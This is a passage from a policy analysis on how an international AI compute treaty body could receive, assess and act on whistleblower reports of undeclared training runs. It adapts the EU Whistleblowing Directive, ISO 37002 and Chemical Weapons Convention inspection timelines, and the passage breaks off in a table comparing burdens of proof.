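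The authorities that NEIWA surveyed protect anonymous users with encryption and by not recording internet addresses. These measures limit what the authority learns, but the lab can still see that a computer on its own network opened the reporting page. If only six people know about the run, one such visit may be enough to identify the source. The treaty body should warn people never to use a work device or network. It should also put the inbox on the same site as the forms and guidance that lab staff consult for ordinary declarations, so that a visit has an innocent explanation. Software that hides which sites a person visits would also help, but State A may be able to see that she is using it.

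The telephone line should be optional for the treaty body. It would suit former staff who have moved abroad and people who explain themselves badly in writing, but the body could serve most of them through the inbox and meetings. If the body runs a line, it should tell callers about the records before they describe anything.

Meetings are worth keeping because an official can learn more in an hour of conversation than in five rounds of messages. In NEIWA's submission, members asked for discretion to refuse meetings, arguing that a meeting without any prior information wastes an authority's time. A treaty body should be able to decline or postpone a meeting that would expose the employee or that looks like a trap to identify the body's staff, but not merely to save time. Where a meeting is safe, the office should hold it somewhere the employee already has a reason to go, such as a conference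 abroad, and never make it a condition for following up on her report.

The treaty body can set up all of these routes itself, but it can't keep them open inside State A. A government could block the website or treat a visit to it as grounds for questioning. The treaty should forbid both, and the body can test from outside whether State A is blocking the site. Secret monitoring would be much harder to detect, so the employee should assume that State A is watching even if it has promised not to.

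## Deadlines for acknowledgment and feedback

An employee who has sent a report may not know whether the treaty body received it or whether anyone there believed it, and she has to decide how long to wait before trying someone else. The European Union's directive sets deadlines for authorities to answer her, but those deadlines would be too long for the test case, in which the training run ends in ten weeks.

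### The rules

Under Article 11(2)(b), an authority must acknowledge a report promptly, and no later than seven days after receiving it. It may skip the acknowledgment if the reporting person explicitly asked it to, or if it reasonably believes that acknowledging the report would jeopardize the protection of that person's identity. Companies must also acknowledge internal reports within seven days (Article 9(1)(b)), but neither exception applies to them.

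The authority must then give the reporter feedback, which Article 5(13) defines as information on the follow-up it plans or has taken and the grounds for that follow-up. Article 11(2)(d) allows a reasonable time for this, up to three months, or six in duly justified cases, such as a complex subject that needs a lengthy investigation (Recital 67). Under Article 11(2)(e), the authority must also communicate the final outcome of any investigation that the report triggers, following procedures in national law. The directive sets no deadline for communicating the outcome, and a treaty body has no national law to supply one, so it would have to write its own procedure.

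Article 11(2)(d) doesn't specify when an authority's three months for feedback begin, and neither does Recital 67, which repeats the three- and six-month limits. Under Article 9(1)(f), a company counts from its acknowledgment or, if it sent none, from the end of the seven-day period. An authority could therefore count from the day it received the report, or copy the company rule and gain up to a week.

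A treaty should count deadlines from the date a report is received, because that date doesn't depend on what staff do afterwards. If the employee uses the two-way inbox, the system can record the time of receipt and show it to her at once. She sees this confirmation only when she enters her code, and nothing is sent to her phone or home, so the exception for acknowledgments that could endanger her becomes almost unnecessary.

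### The test case by date

Suppose the report reaches the treaty body on 1 March, and the body has copied the directive's deadlines.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The report arrives |
| 7 | 8 March | Last day for the acknowledgment |
| 70 | 10 May | The training run ends |
| 92 | 1 June | Feedback due, counting from receipt |
| 99 | 8 June | Feedback due, counting from an acknowledgment on 8 March |
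| 184 | 1 September | Feedback due after an extension to six months, counting from receipt |

The treaty body could meet every deadline and still not tell the employee what it was doing about her report until three weeks after the run had ended. With an extension, she might wait another three months.

The directive allows an authority to act immediately, and recital 67 mentions the need to address the problem promptly. But an authority could wait until feedback is due before acting on the problem and still not miss a deadline. Under the directive, urgency affects only a person's choice of whom to tell. Recital 62 lists a breach that "requires urgent action" among the reasons to go straight to an authority instead of the employer, but no article then requires the authority to move faster.

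Three months is already tight for some national authorities. In its 2026 submission, NEIWA relayed its members' remark that the time for reviewing a report and referring it for investigation is "quite short". A treaty body that shortened the deadline for every report would probably miss it often. The body needs a separate, shorter deadline for reports about something that will soon be over.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's clock

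Arms control already has such a clock. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, which is Article IX of the treaty, any member state can request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of its annex on verification, sets most of the time limits:

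| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Director-General acknowledges the request | 1 hour |
| The Executive Council may block the inspection | 12 hours after it receives the request |
| The Director-General notifies the state | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the point of entry |
| The state brings inspectors to the edge of the site | 36 hours after they reach the point of entry |
| The state gives access inside | 108 hours after they reach the point of entry |
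| Inspectors finish | 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more |
| Inspectors submit a preliminary report | 72 hours after their return |

The 108 hours consist of 36 hours for transport and up to 72 hours for negotiating the site's boundary. Even if a state used all of its time, 12 hours' notice, 108 hours to get inside and 84 hours of inspection would total 204 hours, or eight and a half days.

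This speed depends on preparation. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), the organization that implements the Convention can send a team in under 24 hours to investigate alleged chemical weapons use, because it has a dedicated inspection division with its own staff and funding. The time limits for challenge inspections are less proven, because no state requested one in the Convention's first two decades.

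The comparison with the directive is also inexact, because only a member state can start the Convention's clock, and a state that accuses another has normally checked its evidence first. The treaty body's reports office would start with a message from someone it does not know, so it would have to do its hardest work before reaching the point at which the Convention's one-hour limit applies.

The Convention also has a slower procedure, in which a state asks for clarification. The Executive Council forwards the question within 24 hours, and the other state has ten days to answer. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state that asked can request a special session of all the members. This would suit an honest dispute, such as whether two short training runs count as one long one. If a run were hidden, the procedure would warn State A on the second day and leave ten days at the end.

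### A separate clock for urgent reports

The treaty body can calculate its own limit by counting back from the end of the run. If an inspection takes up to eight and a half days from notice to finish, State A must receive notice by day 61 (1 May) at the latest. Earlier notice would be better, because the lab performs about 2.4 × 10^24 operations a week with the 10,000 chips in the technician's example. Each week of delay therefore adds more than twice the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

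A better rule would give the reports office a quarter of the time remaining when the report arrived. In the test case, the office would have to decide by day 17, or 18 March, whether to request an inspection. If State A then used every hour the Convention allows, and the inspectors needed a day to travel, they would finish by 28 March, six weeks before the end of the run.

The fraction is a judgment, but it has some support. An employee who can safely log in every two weeks would have time to answer one set of questions before day 17. In the earlier example of 1,000 anonymous reports, one set of questions removed most of the false reports. Waiting for answers to a second set would take two more weeks and improve the odds less.

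The rule also works for shorter periods, down to 12 days, when the office has three days to decide and nine are left for the inspection. With less than 12 days left, the office should decide within 24 hours. If fewer than nine and a half days remain, the inspectors will finish in time only if State A doesn't use its full allowance.

To apply the rule, the office must read every report within a day, including at weekends, and the reporting form must ask when the breach will end or the evidence will disappear. If the employee doesn't know, the office could assume 28 days, which would give it a week. Some people will exaggerate the urgency to hurry the office into a mistake. Staff should therefore check a report sooner when the deadline is short, but still require the same amount of evidence before requesting an inspection.

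The deadline would be useless if the governing council could stop an inspection by not voting. The draft treaty's Article X requires a majority of the council to approve a challenge inspection. Under the Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may vote. A treaty body should copy this rule, because the inspection then goes ahead even if the council delays. A small panel that met weekly could apply the rule between meetings by voting through secure messages.

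Other parts of the Convention's procedure would do harm if a treaty body copied them. A request must contain all appropriate information behind the suspicion, and the Director-General passes the request on to the suspected state. If the information came from one of six employees, passing it on would give State A the facts that identify her.

The Convention also lets the state protect unrelated secrets during an inspection, for instance by logging off computer systems. In a chemical plant this hides little that the inspectors need, but in a data center it could hide the whole run. While the inspectors wait outside, they monitor vehicles leaving the site, but a trained model can be sent out over a network. A model with 200 billion two-byte weights takes up 400 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about five minutes. Inspectors of data centers would need to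 monitor the network connections as well as the gates.

### What people do when nothing happens

The EU directive's deadlines rest on the belief, stated in recital 63, that lack of confidence in a report's effectiveness is one of the main reasons people don't report. Recital 57, which concerns companies, describes feedback as crucial for building trust and as a way to reduce unnecessary further reports and public disclosures. NEIWA also lists the perception that follow-up is ineffective as a common problem with reporting channels.

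These are the opinions of legislators and officials. The best evidence on escalation comes from *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017), which analyzed 868 cases from a British advice line for whistleblowers. It traced how people raised the same concern repeatedly, whereas earlier research had mostly treated whistleblowing as a single decision to speak up or stay silent. People generally made two or even three attempts inside the organization before going outside it, if they ever did, and they tended to choose a more independent recipient each time. Board Agenda, summarizing what appears to be the same research, adds that the earlier attempts were unsuccessful mainly because the wrongdoing was continuing.

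The study can't show how much feedback matters, partly because no one randomly chose which callers received it. The sample also probably overstates how often a first report fails, since people whose employers dealt with a concern quickly had little reason to call an advice line. Still, the pattern suggests that many reports will reach a treaty body late. If the employee had first raised the run with two managers and waited three weeks for each, she would have used six of her ten weeks.

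It also suggests that reassuring messages have a limited effect. If people report again because the wrongdoing continues, a polite reply from the treaty body won't satisfy an employee who can see that the cluster is still running. An employee who then looks for a recipient more independent than an international organization may well go to a newspaper.

### When the deadline passes without action

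The feedback deadline also matters for public disclosure, because Article 15(1)(a) of the directive protects people who go public after an authority fails to take appropriate action within the period allowed for feedback. Under recital 79, whether action is appropriate depends on objective criteria linked to the authority's duty to check the allegations and end any breach. Closing a case because the breach was clearly minor can count as appropriate action.

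Protection for going public therefore depends on whether the authority acted, not on whether it sent feedback. Suppose an authority secretly prepares a raid and lets the feedback deadline pass without telling the employee anything. If she then calls a journalist, she may have no protection, because appropriate action was under way. The directive's other conditions for going public protect anyone with reasonable grounds to believe that they are met. Article 15(1)(a) lacks those words, so the employee bears the risk of being wrong about whether the authority has acted, which she can't see. She may not know when the deadline falls either, because the directive doesn't say when the period starts and it can be extended to six months.

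In the test case, this route would open on 1 June at the earliest, when the run is over. The employee might rely instead on the ground for a risk of irreversible damage, since no inspection can undo the training. But a court could hold that an undeclared run breaks a reporting rule and does not by itself endanger anyone.

Drafters who copy the deadline must therefore decide whether a missed deadline should also allow the employee to go public. The main reason to allow it is that the treaty body otherwise faces no consequence for inaction. Its director general could ignore the report until the run was over. If she knew that the employee could lawfully speak to the press on a fixed date, she would have more to lose from inaction than from an awkward inspection. Publicity would also inform the treaty's other members, who might act even if the organization would not.

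Governments have good reasons to resist protecting employees who go public after the deadline. They might accept a narrow exception to their secrecy laws for reports to a small, vetted office, but a newspaper would reveal the same facts to every rival and intelligence service. A story published the day before an inspection could also give the lab time to erase its logs. A planted source could wait for the deadline, then publish a false accusation against State A with the treaty's protection. Publicity would also put the employee at greater risk.

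The consequence is worth copying in a narrower form, because a deadline that nobody can enforce would fail in the cases that matter most. Once the urgent deadline has passed, the employee should be able to ask the panel of independent judges whether the treaty body is taking appropriate action. The judges would read the file, and if they found that it was not, they would give the office three days to correct this before telling her their answer. If she received a no, or no answer within a week, she could go public, but only with the facts that the limited secrecy override covers.

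This way, she would not have to guess. A planted source would learn little from a yes, which could mean either that an inspection was coming or that the office had properly checked the report and closed the case. A no would be more damaging, because the lab would learn that nobody was acting, but it should be rare if the office gets a chance to correct itself first. In the test case, she could ask on 19 March and have her answer by 26 March, with more than six weeks of the run left.

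The treaty body could create this procedure by itself, but protection for going public would require a duty on states. If State A broke that duty, the rule would still give other members a clear legal basis for taking her in.

### Feedback that the lab may read

The directive requires feedback to cover action that the authority plans as well as action it has taken. If a treaty body told a reporter that it planned to inspect a site, it could be warning the lab. The lab's security officer might have written the report to find out whether the treaty body already knew about a training run. Or the report might come from a genuine employee, but the police might have found the access code to her inbox and be reading her messages.

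Recital 57 limits feedback from companies to information that would not prejudice an investigation or affect the rights of the accused. Recital 66, on feedback from authorities, has no such limit. A treaty body needs one, and the simplest test is whether a message would still be harmless if the lab read it.

That test rules out most of what an employee wants to know while the run continues. Complete silence would be worse, however, since she might conclude that nobody had read her report. The treaty body could instead release information in stages:

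| Stage | What the reporting person learns |
|---|---|
| On arrival | The report's date and time of receipt |
| Every 14 days | That an official has read the report, and the date of the next message |
| Once inspectors are on the site, or once the reported end date has passed | Whether the treaty body has acted or closed the case, with a general reason |
| When the case ends | The outcome, without details that could identify anyone |

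The message sent every 14 days should have the same wording for everyone, whether or not the office plans an inspection. It must also be true for everyone, so it can't say that an investigation is under way. Article 13(c) of the European Union's directive requires authorities to publish the type and timing of feedback. If the treaty body similarly publishes the stages in advance, the employee will know that a bland message doesn't mean the office has rejected the report.

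The office's questions can also reveal its intentions. If it asks the employee whether an inspection request may mention the number of chips, she and anyone else reading her inbox will know that a request is likely. The office should ask every source which facts it may use at the beginning, before it has decided anything.

The most difficult choice is when to tell people that the office has rejected their reports. In the example of 1,000 anonymous reports, about 46 would lead to inspections. If the office promptly told the other 954 people that it had closed their cases, anyone who had not received such a notice could infer that inspectors were coming. The office would therefore have to hold back those notices until the third stage. It could still quickly refuse complaints about pay and other matters plainly outside the treaty, because nobody could infer anything about inspections from those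 refusals.

This delay would harm genuine employees. In the same example, the office's checks wrongly rejected 14 true reports. The people who sent them would keep receiving the standard message for weeks, believing that somebody might be acting, when the office had already stopped. Some could have corrected a mistake or taken their evidence to another government if they had known. The office could reduce the harm by sending a second set of questions to every reporter, including those it had rejected, and reopening a case when an answer changed its assessment. Even so, some hidden runs would still finish while the people who reported them waited.

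Staged feedback also places a personal burden on the employee. She would learn of the inspection when the inspectors arrived, at the same time as her colleagues and too late to arrange to be elsewhere. The first message should warn all sources that inspectors may come at any time or not at all, so that they can decide early what to keep at home and whom to tell.

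## Assessing reports, following them up and passing them on

Before inspectors can travel to State A, the reports office has to decide whether the employee's report is likely to be true, how much it matters, and how to check it without exposing her. The EU directive gives authorities a broad duty to follow up on reports and some freedom to set aside weak ones. It also requires them to pass on reports they have no power to deal with. A treaty body that copied this rule could end up sending the employee's report to her own government.

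### What follow-up means

Article 5(12) defines follow-up as any action by the recipient of a report, or by a competent authority, to assess the accuracy of the allegations and, where relevant, address the breach. Its examples include an investigation, a prosecution, an action to recover funds, and closure of the procedure. Because closure counts, an authority can meet the definition by checking one fact and then closing the case.

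A treaty body could assess a report's accuracy much as a national authority does, but it couldn't prosecute anyone or switch off a computing cluster. It could request an inspection and tell the treaty's members what the inspectors found, so its definition of "follow-up" should list those actions instead.

Article 11(2)(c) requires authorities to follow up "diligently", a word the directive never defines. Recital 61 treats a lack of diligence as a separate failing from slowness and from inaction after an enquiry has confirmed a breach, so diligence presumably means care in checking. The European Commission's 2024 report on the directive, available on EU Monitor, describes the duty as making sure that reports are "properly investigated and acted upon", but "properly" is no clearer than "diligently".

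ISO's more useful definition describes an investigation as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for establishing facts and judging objectively whether wrongdoing has occurred, is occurring or is likely to occur. A treaty body could turn this into a testable duty by requiring staff to check every checkable claim against at least one source other than the reporting person, record the result and their reasons, and get a second official's agreement before closing a case. The independent judges who review whether the body is taking appropriate action would then have a standard to apply.

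### Closing cases and setting priorities

The directive lets member states allow their authorities to reduce their workload in three ways. An authority may close a case if it decides, after duly assessing it, that the breach is clearly minor (Article 11(3)). It may also close a repetitive report, one that adds no meaningful new information to an earlier report whose case has ended, unless new legal or factual circumstances justify a different response (Article 11(4)). An authority that receives a large number of reports may deal first with serious breaches or breaches of essential provisions, but it must still meet the feedback deadline for the others (Article 11(5)).

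The rule on minor breaches could cause problems in an AI treaty. According to Recital 70, it should relieve authorities of, among other things, reports about "ancillary provisions, for instance provisions on documentation or notification obligations". This is reasonable inside the EU, because a factory that files a form late has usually done less harm than one that pollutes a river. But failing to declare a training run also breaches a notification obligation, which in the test case is the treaty's central obligation. State A's lawyers could cite the recital to argue that the office should have closed the case. A treaty should therefore provide that a failure to declare a run can never be treated as minor merely because it is a failure to notify. The office could still close a case about a declaration that arrived two days late, and under Article 11(3) the person who reported it would keep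 her protection.

The rule on repetitive reports is risky for a different reason. If a second of the six employees reports the same facts about the same run, her report adds no new detail but makes the allegation considerably more credible. Suppose the office gives the first report a one in four chance of being true, and a second, independent report is five times as likely to arrive if the run exists as if it doesn't. The chance then rises to about 63%. If the same person sent both reports, it stays at 25%. The office can't tell from an anonymous inbox whether the reports came from one person or two, so it should ask each source for a detail that the other didn't give. It should merge matching reports into one file and reopen a closed case when a new person repeats the allegation.

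Article 11(5) is designed for accidental floods of reports, but State A could cause one deliberately. If it suspected that somebody was about to report a breach, it could send the office 5,000 invented reports in a week. Prioritising serious breaches would not help, because the invented reports could allege serious breaches too. The office would do better to prioritise reports with details it can check.

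In the EU, courts can review decisions to close a case as minor or repetitive or to deny it priority (recital 103). A treaty body has no such court above it, so its panel of judges would have to review these decisions. Apart from that, the treaty body can adopt all three rules, once amended, without anyone's cooperation.

### Triage and the danger to the source

ISO 37002 treats triage as a normal stage of every case. It defines triage as assessing the initial report to categorize it, take preliminary measures, set its priority and assign it for further handling. The factors to consider include the likelihood and severity of the harm.

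Multiplying likelihood by severity is the obvious way to rank reports, but it can go badly wrong. Suppose three reports arrive on the same morning:

| Report | Chance that it is true | Undeclared operations alleged | Chance × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer describes a hidden run and gives its location | 30% | 2.4 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| An auditor finds that a declared run is slightly larger than its declaration | 90% | 2 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
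| An unknown sender alleges a gigantic run somewhere in State A | 1% | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The vaguest report ranks first, because a person who invents a run can make it as large as she likes. The office should count the alleged size only where the report contains facts that would let somebody check it, which would put the engineer's report first.

Two commercial checklists suggest what assessors might consider. Whistlelink's *Guidance for Assessing Reports of Wrongdoings* (2023) includes whether the source has first-hand knowledge or is relying on hearsay, whether corroboration is available, and whether somebody must secure evidence before it disappears. StoneTurn's *The Anatomy of a Whistleblowing Investigation* (2022), a consultancy's one-page chart, has a similar list. Both also include the risk to the organization's reputation. A treaty body should leave reputation out, because the reports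 most likely to embarrass it are those about its most powerful members.

The preliminary measures need changing too. A company can suspend the suspect or lock his files, but a treaty body can only preserve evidence held outside the lab, for instance by saving power data before a grid operator overwrites it.

ISO 37002 splits its clause on assessment in two. Clause 8.3.1 covers the reported wrongdoing, and clause 8.3.2 covers "assessing and preventing risks of detrimental conduct", which is harm to the whistleblower or others connected with the report. The directive has no such separate step and doesn't require anyone to assess at the start what might happen to the particular whistleblower.

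Another reason to keep the two assessments apart is that if danger to the source lowered a report's priority, the states that punished informants most harshly would receive the fewest inspections. The office should check reports even when the source is in danger, and take that danger into account when deciding how to check them.

### The hidden run, step by step

In the test case, the office would start with the list of runs that State A has declared. The employee may not know that a ministry declared her run, in which case the office can close the file within an hour. If the run isn't on the list, the office can look for computing power that the declarations don't explain. Suppose export records show that 60,000 suitable chips have entered State A, while its declarations account for 48,000. The other 12,000 could supply a cluster of 10,000, though they could also be in storage or doing work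 that nobody has to declare.

Severity is easier to judge. The run is far above the draft treaty's ceiling and nobody can undo it, so the office should give the case high priority.

The assessor then considers who else could have known. Only six people knew, so an outsider would have found it hard to invent accurate details. This makes the report more credible, but it also puts the source in more danger. StoneTurn's chart has separate questions on this danger, including the source's relationship with the organization, any immediate threat to her, her own involvement in the wrongdoing, and how likely confidentiality is to hold. Suppose she is a foreign engineer whose visa depends on the lab, and she helped to build the cluster. If the lab dismissed her, she might have to leave the country, and if State A prosecuted anyone, it could prosecute her as a participant. The office should know these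 risks before it makes any inquiry.

The remaining step is to work out what each inquiry would reveal:

| Inquiry | Who would learn of it | What they could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Search the office's own copy of all declarations | Nobody outside the office | Nothing |
| Order satellite images of a whole region | The image supplier | An interest in the region |
| Ask a chip supplier about deliveries to the lab | The supplier, and perhaps the lab | That somebody suspects the lab |
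| Ask State A for an explanation | State A, and probably the lab | That somebody may have talked |

The office should work down this list and stop as soon as it has enough to request an inspection. The order matters more for a treaty body than for a national authority, which can often search a building on the day of its first inquiry. The office also needs its own copy of the declarations, because asking another department for one lab's file would reveal which lab is under suspicion.

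Clause 8.4 of ISO 37002 continues the division while the organization addresses the report, and clause 8.5 covers concluding the case. StoneTurn recommends reviewing the risks to the source even after the case concludes, which is sensible here because the lab may keep trying to identify her long after the inspectors have left.

### Passing a report on

Article 11(6) of the Directive requires an authority that receives a report but lacks the competence to address the breach to transmit it to the competent authority, securely and within a reasonable time. It must tell the reporting person without delay that it has done so, but it doesn't need her consent. Article 16 requires her consent before anyone discloses her identity beyond "authorised staff members competent to receive or follow up on reports". That phrase doesn't specify which authority the staff belong to, so one could read it as allowing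 the first authority to send her name with the report.

Referral works well enough when an employee in Lyon reports a bank to the food regulator. Both regulators must follow the same confidentiality rules, and neither is likely to be complicit in any wrongdoing by the bank. Recital 65 adds that an authority with the power to refer a report should ensure that the receiving authority follows it up appropriately.

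A treaty body that applied Article 11(6) literally would have to send a report of an undeclared run to the authority competent to address it. The treaty body can verify the run, but it can't order the lab to stop. State A can, through its ministries, regulators and police. On a plain reading, the report would therefore have to go to State A, which may be hiding the run. Article 11(6) has no exception for an authority that colludes with the perpetrator. The directive addresses that danger by protecting people who go public.

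The draft treaty raises a similar problem. Article X would require states to set up domestic channels "interoperable" with the treaty body's channel. If that means reports flow in both directions, an employee might avoid her government's channel and still have her report passed to it. The draft would also let the Executive Council respond to a suspicion by asking states for additional information, and a question to State A might be enough to warn the lab.

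### A changed rule for referral

In place of Article 11(6), the treaty body could adopt the following rule:

1. The office passes on a matter only if the person who reported it has agreed to that particular recipient. Silence does not count as agreement.
2. The office never passes a matter to an authority that may have taken part in the breach or known about it, or to one that takes orders from such an authority. In case of doubt, it treats the authority as implicated.
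3. The office sends a summary in its own words, never the report itself, and leaves out anything from which the recipient could work out who the source is.
4. The recipient must agree beforehand not to look for the source, not to pass the summary on, and to tell the office by a fixed date what it has done.
5. The office keeps its own file open until it knows the result, and takes the matter back if the recipient does nothing.

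The requirement to rewrite the report is compatible with Article 12(3), which has staff forward misdirected reports unmodified. That article covers forwarding within one authority, where the designated staff need every detail. A summary for outsiders should contain only what they need to act.

Suppose the employee also mentions that the lab's chips came from State C without an export license. State C's customs service can investigate the exporter and probably had no part in the run. If the employee agrees, the office could send the customs service the exporter's name and the approximate month of shipment. The office shouldn't do so if State C shares customs intelligence with State A and won't promise to withhold this information.

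The rule delays the remedy when the lab has deceived its own government. State A's regulators could then cut the cluster's power the afternoon the report arrived, while an inspection might take four weeks from that day. The office would have to forgo the faster remedy because it can't tell from outside whether the government knew. It would be wrong to risk the employee's safety by assuming the government didn't know, but the delay need not last until the end of the case.

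Once inspectors reach the site, State A knows of the suspicion anyway, and the inspectors can give its government their own measurements. An honest government could stop the run that day.

Referral from national authorities to the treaty body is also worth encouraging. Article 11(2)(f) requires national authorities to transmit information from reports to the competent EU institutions, where EU or national law provides for this. A treaty could similarly oblige national authorities to send the treaty body any report of an undeclared run, again with the source's consent. The "interoperable" channels should carry reports only in this direction. The treaty body can bind itself to the five rules, but it depends on states to send it reports and to keep the promises a recipient makes under the fourth rule, and a government that is hiding a run will do neither.

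### False and planted reports

Article 23(2) requires states to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for people who knowingly report false information, and to provide for compensation for the damage those reports cause. Under Recital 102, the penalties are meant to deter malicious reports and preserve the system's credibility, but they should not be so heavy that they discourage honest people from reporting.

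A treaty body can't impose such penalties, and it should be wary of asking states to do so. Suppose the lab learns of an inspection, moves the work elsewhere and erases its logs. The inspectors find nothing, and State A prosecutes the engineer for a false report. To prevent this, the treaty should forbid states to prosecute anyone for a false report unless the body's panel of judges has first found that the person knew it was false. An inspection that finds nothing should not be enough to prove this.

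The penalty is no use against a hostile state that plants a report, because the author will be either unknown or under that state's protection. The treaty could make planting a report a violation by the state, but the office could rarely prove it, because the inbox conceals every sender's address to protect honest sources.

Compensation is easier to keep, since the treaty body can pay it without knowing who lied. If an 84-hour inspection idled 10,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, the lab would lose $1.68 million. A fund that all members contribute to could cover that. Compensation would also make an honest lab less hostile to inspectors, though it would not deter the forger.

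The main defense is therefore corroboration, meaning evidence for the report from another source. Like the questions in the inbox, it stops cranks far more reliably than professionals. A rival state could pick a real data center with high power use, visible cooling equipment and recent chip deliveries, and write a false report to fit. Checks on all three would support the report without showing that the chips were training an undeclared model.

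A useful check concerns something that would be different if the report were false and that a forger could not easily observe. For example, the pattern of power use over several weeks is better than the total, because the power used to serve customers tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while a training run continues through the night. This is not conclusive, because a lab can process other work at night.

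The office also has to make sure that a report and the evidence that seems to confirm it have separate origins. Under Article X of the draft treaty, member states' own intelligence gathering is a key source of information for the treaty body. A rival state could therefore openly submit satellite images of a site and, a week later, have someone posing as an employee report the same site anonymously. The two would appear to confirm each other although one government had produced both. The office should not treat evidence from a state with an interest in the outcome as corroborating an anonymous report unless it can check that evidence itself.

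Missing corroboration can also mislead. A lab that generates its own electricity won't appear in the grid data, so the lack of a spike there is weak evidence that no run exists.

### How much evidence to require

Article X allows a challenge inspection upon "credible information" but doesn't define the term. The treaty body will be tempted to define it strictly, because every inspection that finds nothing embarrasses it and nobody sees the runs it misses.

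The earlier example of 1,000 anonymous reports, of which 50 are true, shows the drawback. The last row adds another question, which again 80% of the real insiders and 10% of the others answer correctly. Each true report concerns a different run.

| Evidence required | True reports left | False reports left | Inspections that find a run | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained power use | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 |
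| The same, plus one verified detail | 36 | about 10 | 79% | 14 |
| The same, plus two verified details | 29 | about 1 | 97% | 21 |

Requiring the second detail would prevent about nine fruitless inspections but let about seven more hidden runs finish. The requirement would therefore do more harm than good if a completed run is much more harmful than a wasted inspection.

The draft treaty would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state's territory, unless a majority of the Executive Council changed the number. If all the sites in the example were in one country, 20 inspections would find about six runs if chosen on power use alone, about 16 with one verified detail, and about 19 with two. The office should therefore rank its cases and inspect the strongest. It should also hold several inspections in reserve, because State A could plant convincing reports about itself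 early in the year to use up the allowance.

A strict standard also shifts risk onto the source. If the office won't act without a document, the engineer has to copy one, and the lab's systems may record who opened the file. The office should rely on details that she already knows and that it can verify elsewhere.

Steps with more serious consequences should require stronger evidence. A report that could be true should be enough to justify a search of the declarations, which takes an hour and reveals nothing to outsiders. An inspection should require at least one verified detail that a forger would have struggled to learn. A finding that State A broke the treaty should require the inspectors' own measurements.

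## Protection from retaliation and legal liability

Once inspectors reach the site, the lab's managers will wonder who made the report, and they will have only six people to suspect. The reports office can keep the name secret, but it can't stop them from guessing. A chapter of the European Union's directive covers what should happen next, mostly by setting duties for national courts, employers and prosecutors.

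### The ban on retaliation and the duty to help

Article 5(11) of the Directive defines retaliation as any direct or indirect act or omission in a work-related context that is prompted by a report or public disclosure and causes or may cause unjustified harm to the reporting person. Article 19 requires states to prohibit every form of retaliation, including threats and attempts, and lists fifteen examples. These include dismissal and demotion, as well as less obvious forms such as withholding training, writing a bad reference, blacklisting someone across an industry, and psychiatric or medical referrals.

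A long list of prohibited forms of retaliation is useful at an AI lab, because a manager there can end an engineer's research by removing her access to the computing cluster, without changing her title or salary. She could call that a transfer of duties or disadvantageous treatment. Blacklisting would hurt her more than it would hurt most people, because few companies train very large models.

The words "work-related context" seriously limit this protection, however. If the lab stops sponsoring a foreign engineer's visa, that is probably retaliation, but the deportation that follows is an act of the state. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, find a similar gap in a proposed American law. They propose letting the engineer stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. Protection that began only after she won her case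 would be too late, because she would already have left the country.

Article 20 requires states to give people access to support, including free and independent advice, help from authorities in dealing with whichever body is responsible for protecting them, and legal aid in criminal cases and cross-border civil cases. States may also offer financial and psychological support. Where national law provides for it, an authority can certify that a person qualifies for protection, and she could show that certificate to a court or an employer.

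### Immunity for what she discloses and how she got it

An employee who reports a hidden run has almost certainly broken a confidentiality agreement. Under Article 21(2), she is not liable for this if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. The rule does not override national law on classified information. Article 21(7) extends the immunity to lawsuits over defamation, copyright, data protection and other matters, and lets her rely on the report to seek their dismissal.

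The necessity test applies to each item the hardware engineer discloses. If she gives the site, the number of chips and the dates, she is protected. If she also sends the model's weights, the lab can argue that they weren't needed to show that a run was taking place, and Article 21(4) leaves her liable for whatever was unnecessary. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that what she discloses is necessary, but the reporting form should tell people what not to send.

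Under Article 21(3), a whistleblower incurs no liability for acquiring the information she reports unless the acquisition was a "self-standing criminal offence", in which case national criminal law applies. Recital 92 gives trespassing and hacking as examples. An engineer who copies a purchase order that she is allowed to read therefore has immunity, even if her contract forbids copying, but she can face prosecution if she guesses the finance director's password to get the same document.

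The exception is reasonable, since a state can't reasonably promise immunity to anyone who breaks into a data center and then files a report. But the directive doesn't define "self-standing", and State A could exploit that by making it a crime to open any file on a "strategic" computer system for a purpose outside one's job. The engineer would then commit an offense by using her own password to open a log so that she could report its contents. A treaty should list the conduct that loses immunity, such as forced entry and bypassing a technical barrier, and say that people always keep their immunity when they open a file with their own authorized access.

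### A dismissal, step by step

Suppose State A has a law modeled on the directive. The hardware engineer reports the run on 1 March, the inspectors leave on 28 March, and on 20 April the lab dismisses her for poor work.

Under the ordinary burden of proof, an employee dismissed after making a report would have to prove that the lab dismissed her because of it. That is very hard, because any written evidence of motive is likely to be in her managers' messages. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right, and a law that requires the employee to prove the motive will usually favor the company.

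Article 21(5) requires the engineer to establish only that she reported and that she suffered a detriment. She doesn't have to show that her manager knew about the report. Her dismissal letter proves the detriment. To prove that she reported, she could produce the code from her inbox or ask the treaty body to release its sealed record. The panel of judges should accept a retaliation case as a good reason to approve the release. Once she has established both, the court presumes retaliation, and the lab must prove that it dismissed her on "duly justified grounds". Written warnings from January would help the lab, as would evidence that it had dismissed others for the same mistakes, but a bad review written in April would not help much.

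American laws divide the burden differently. The text of California's SB 53, as published by FindLaw, has a harder first step for the employee and a harder second step for the company:

| | Directive, Article 21(5) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The employee must show | That she reported and suffered harm | That, more likely than not, her report contributed to the harm |
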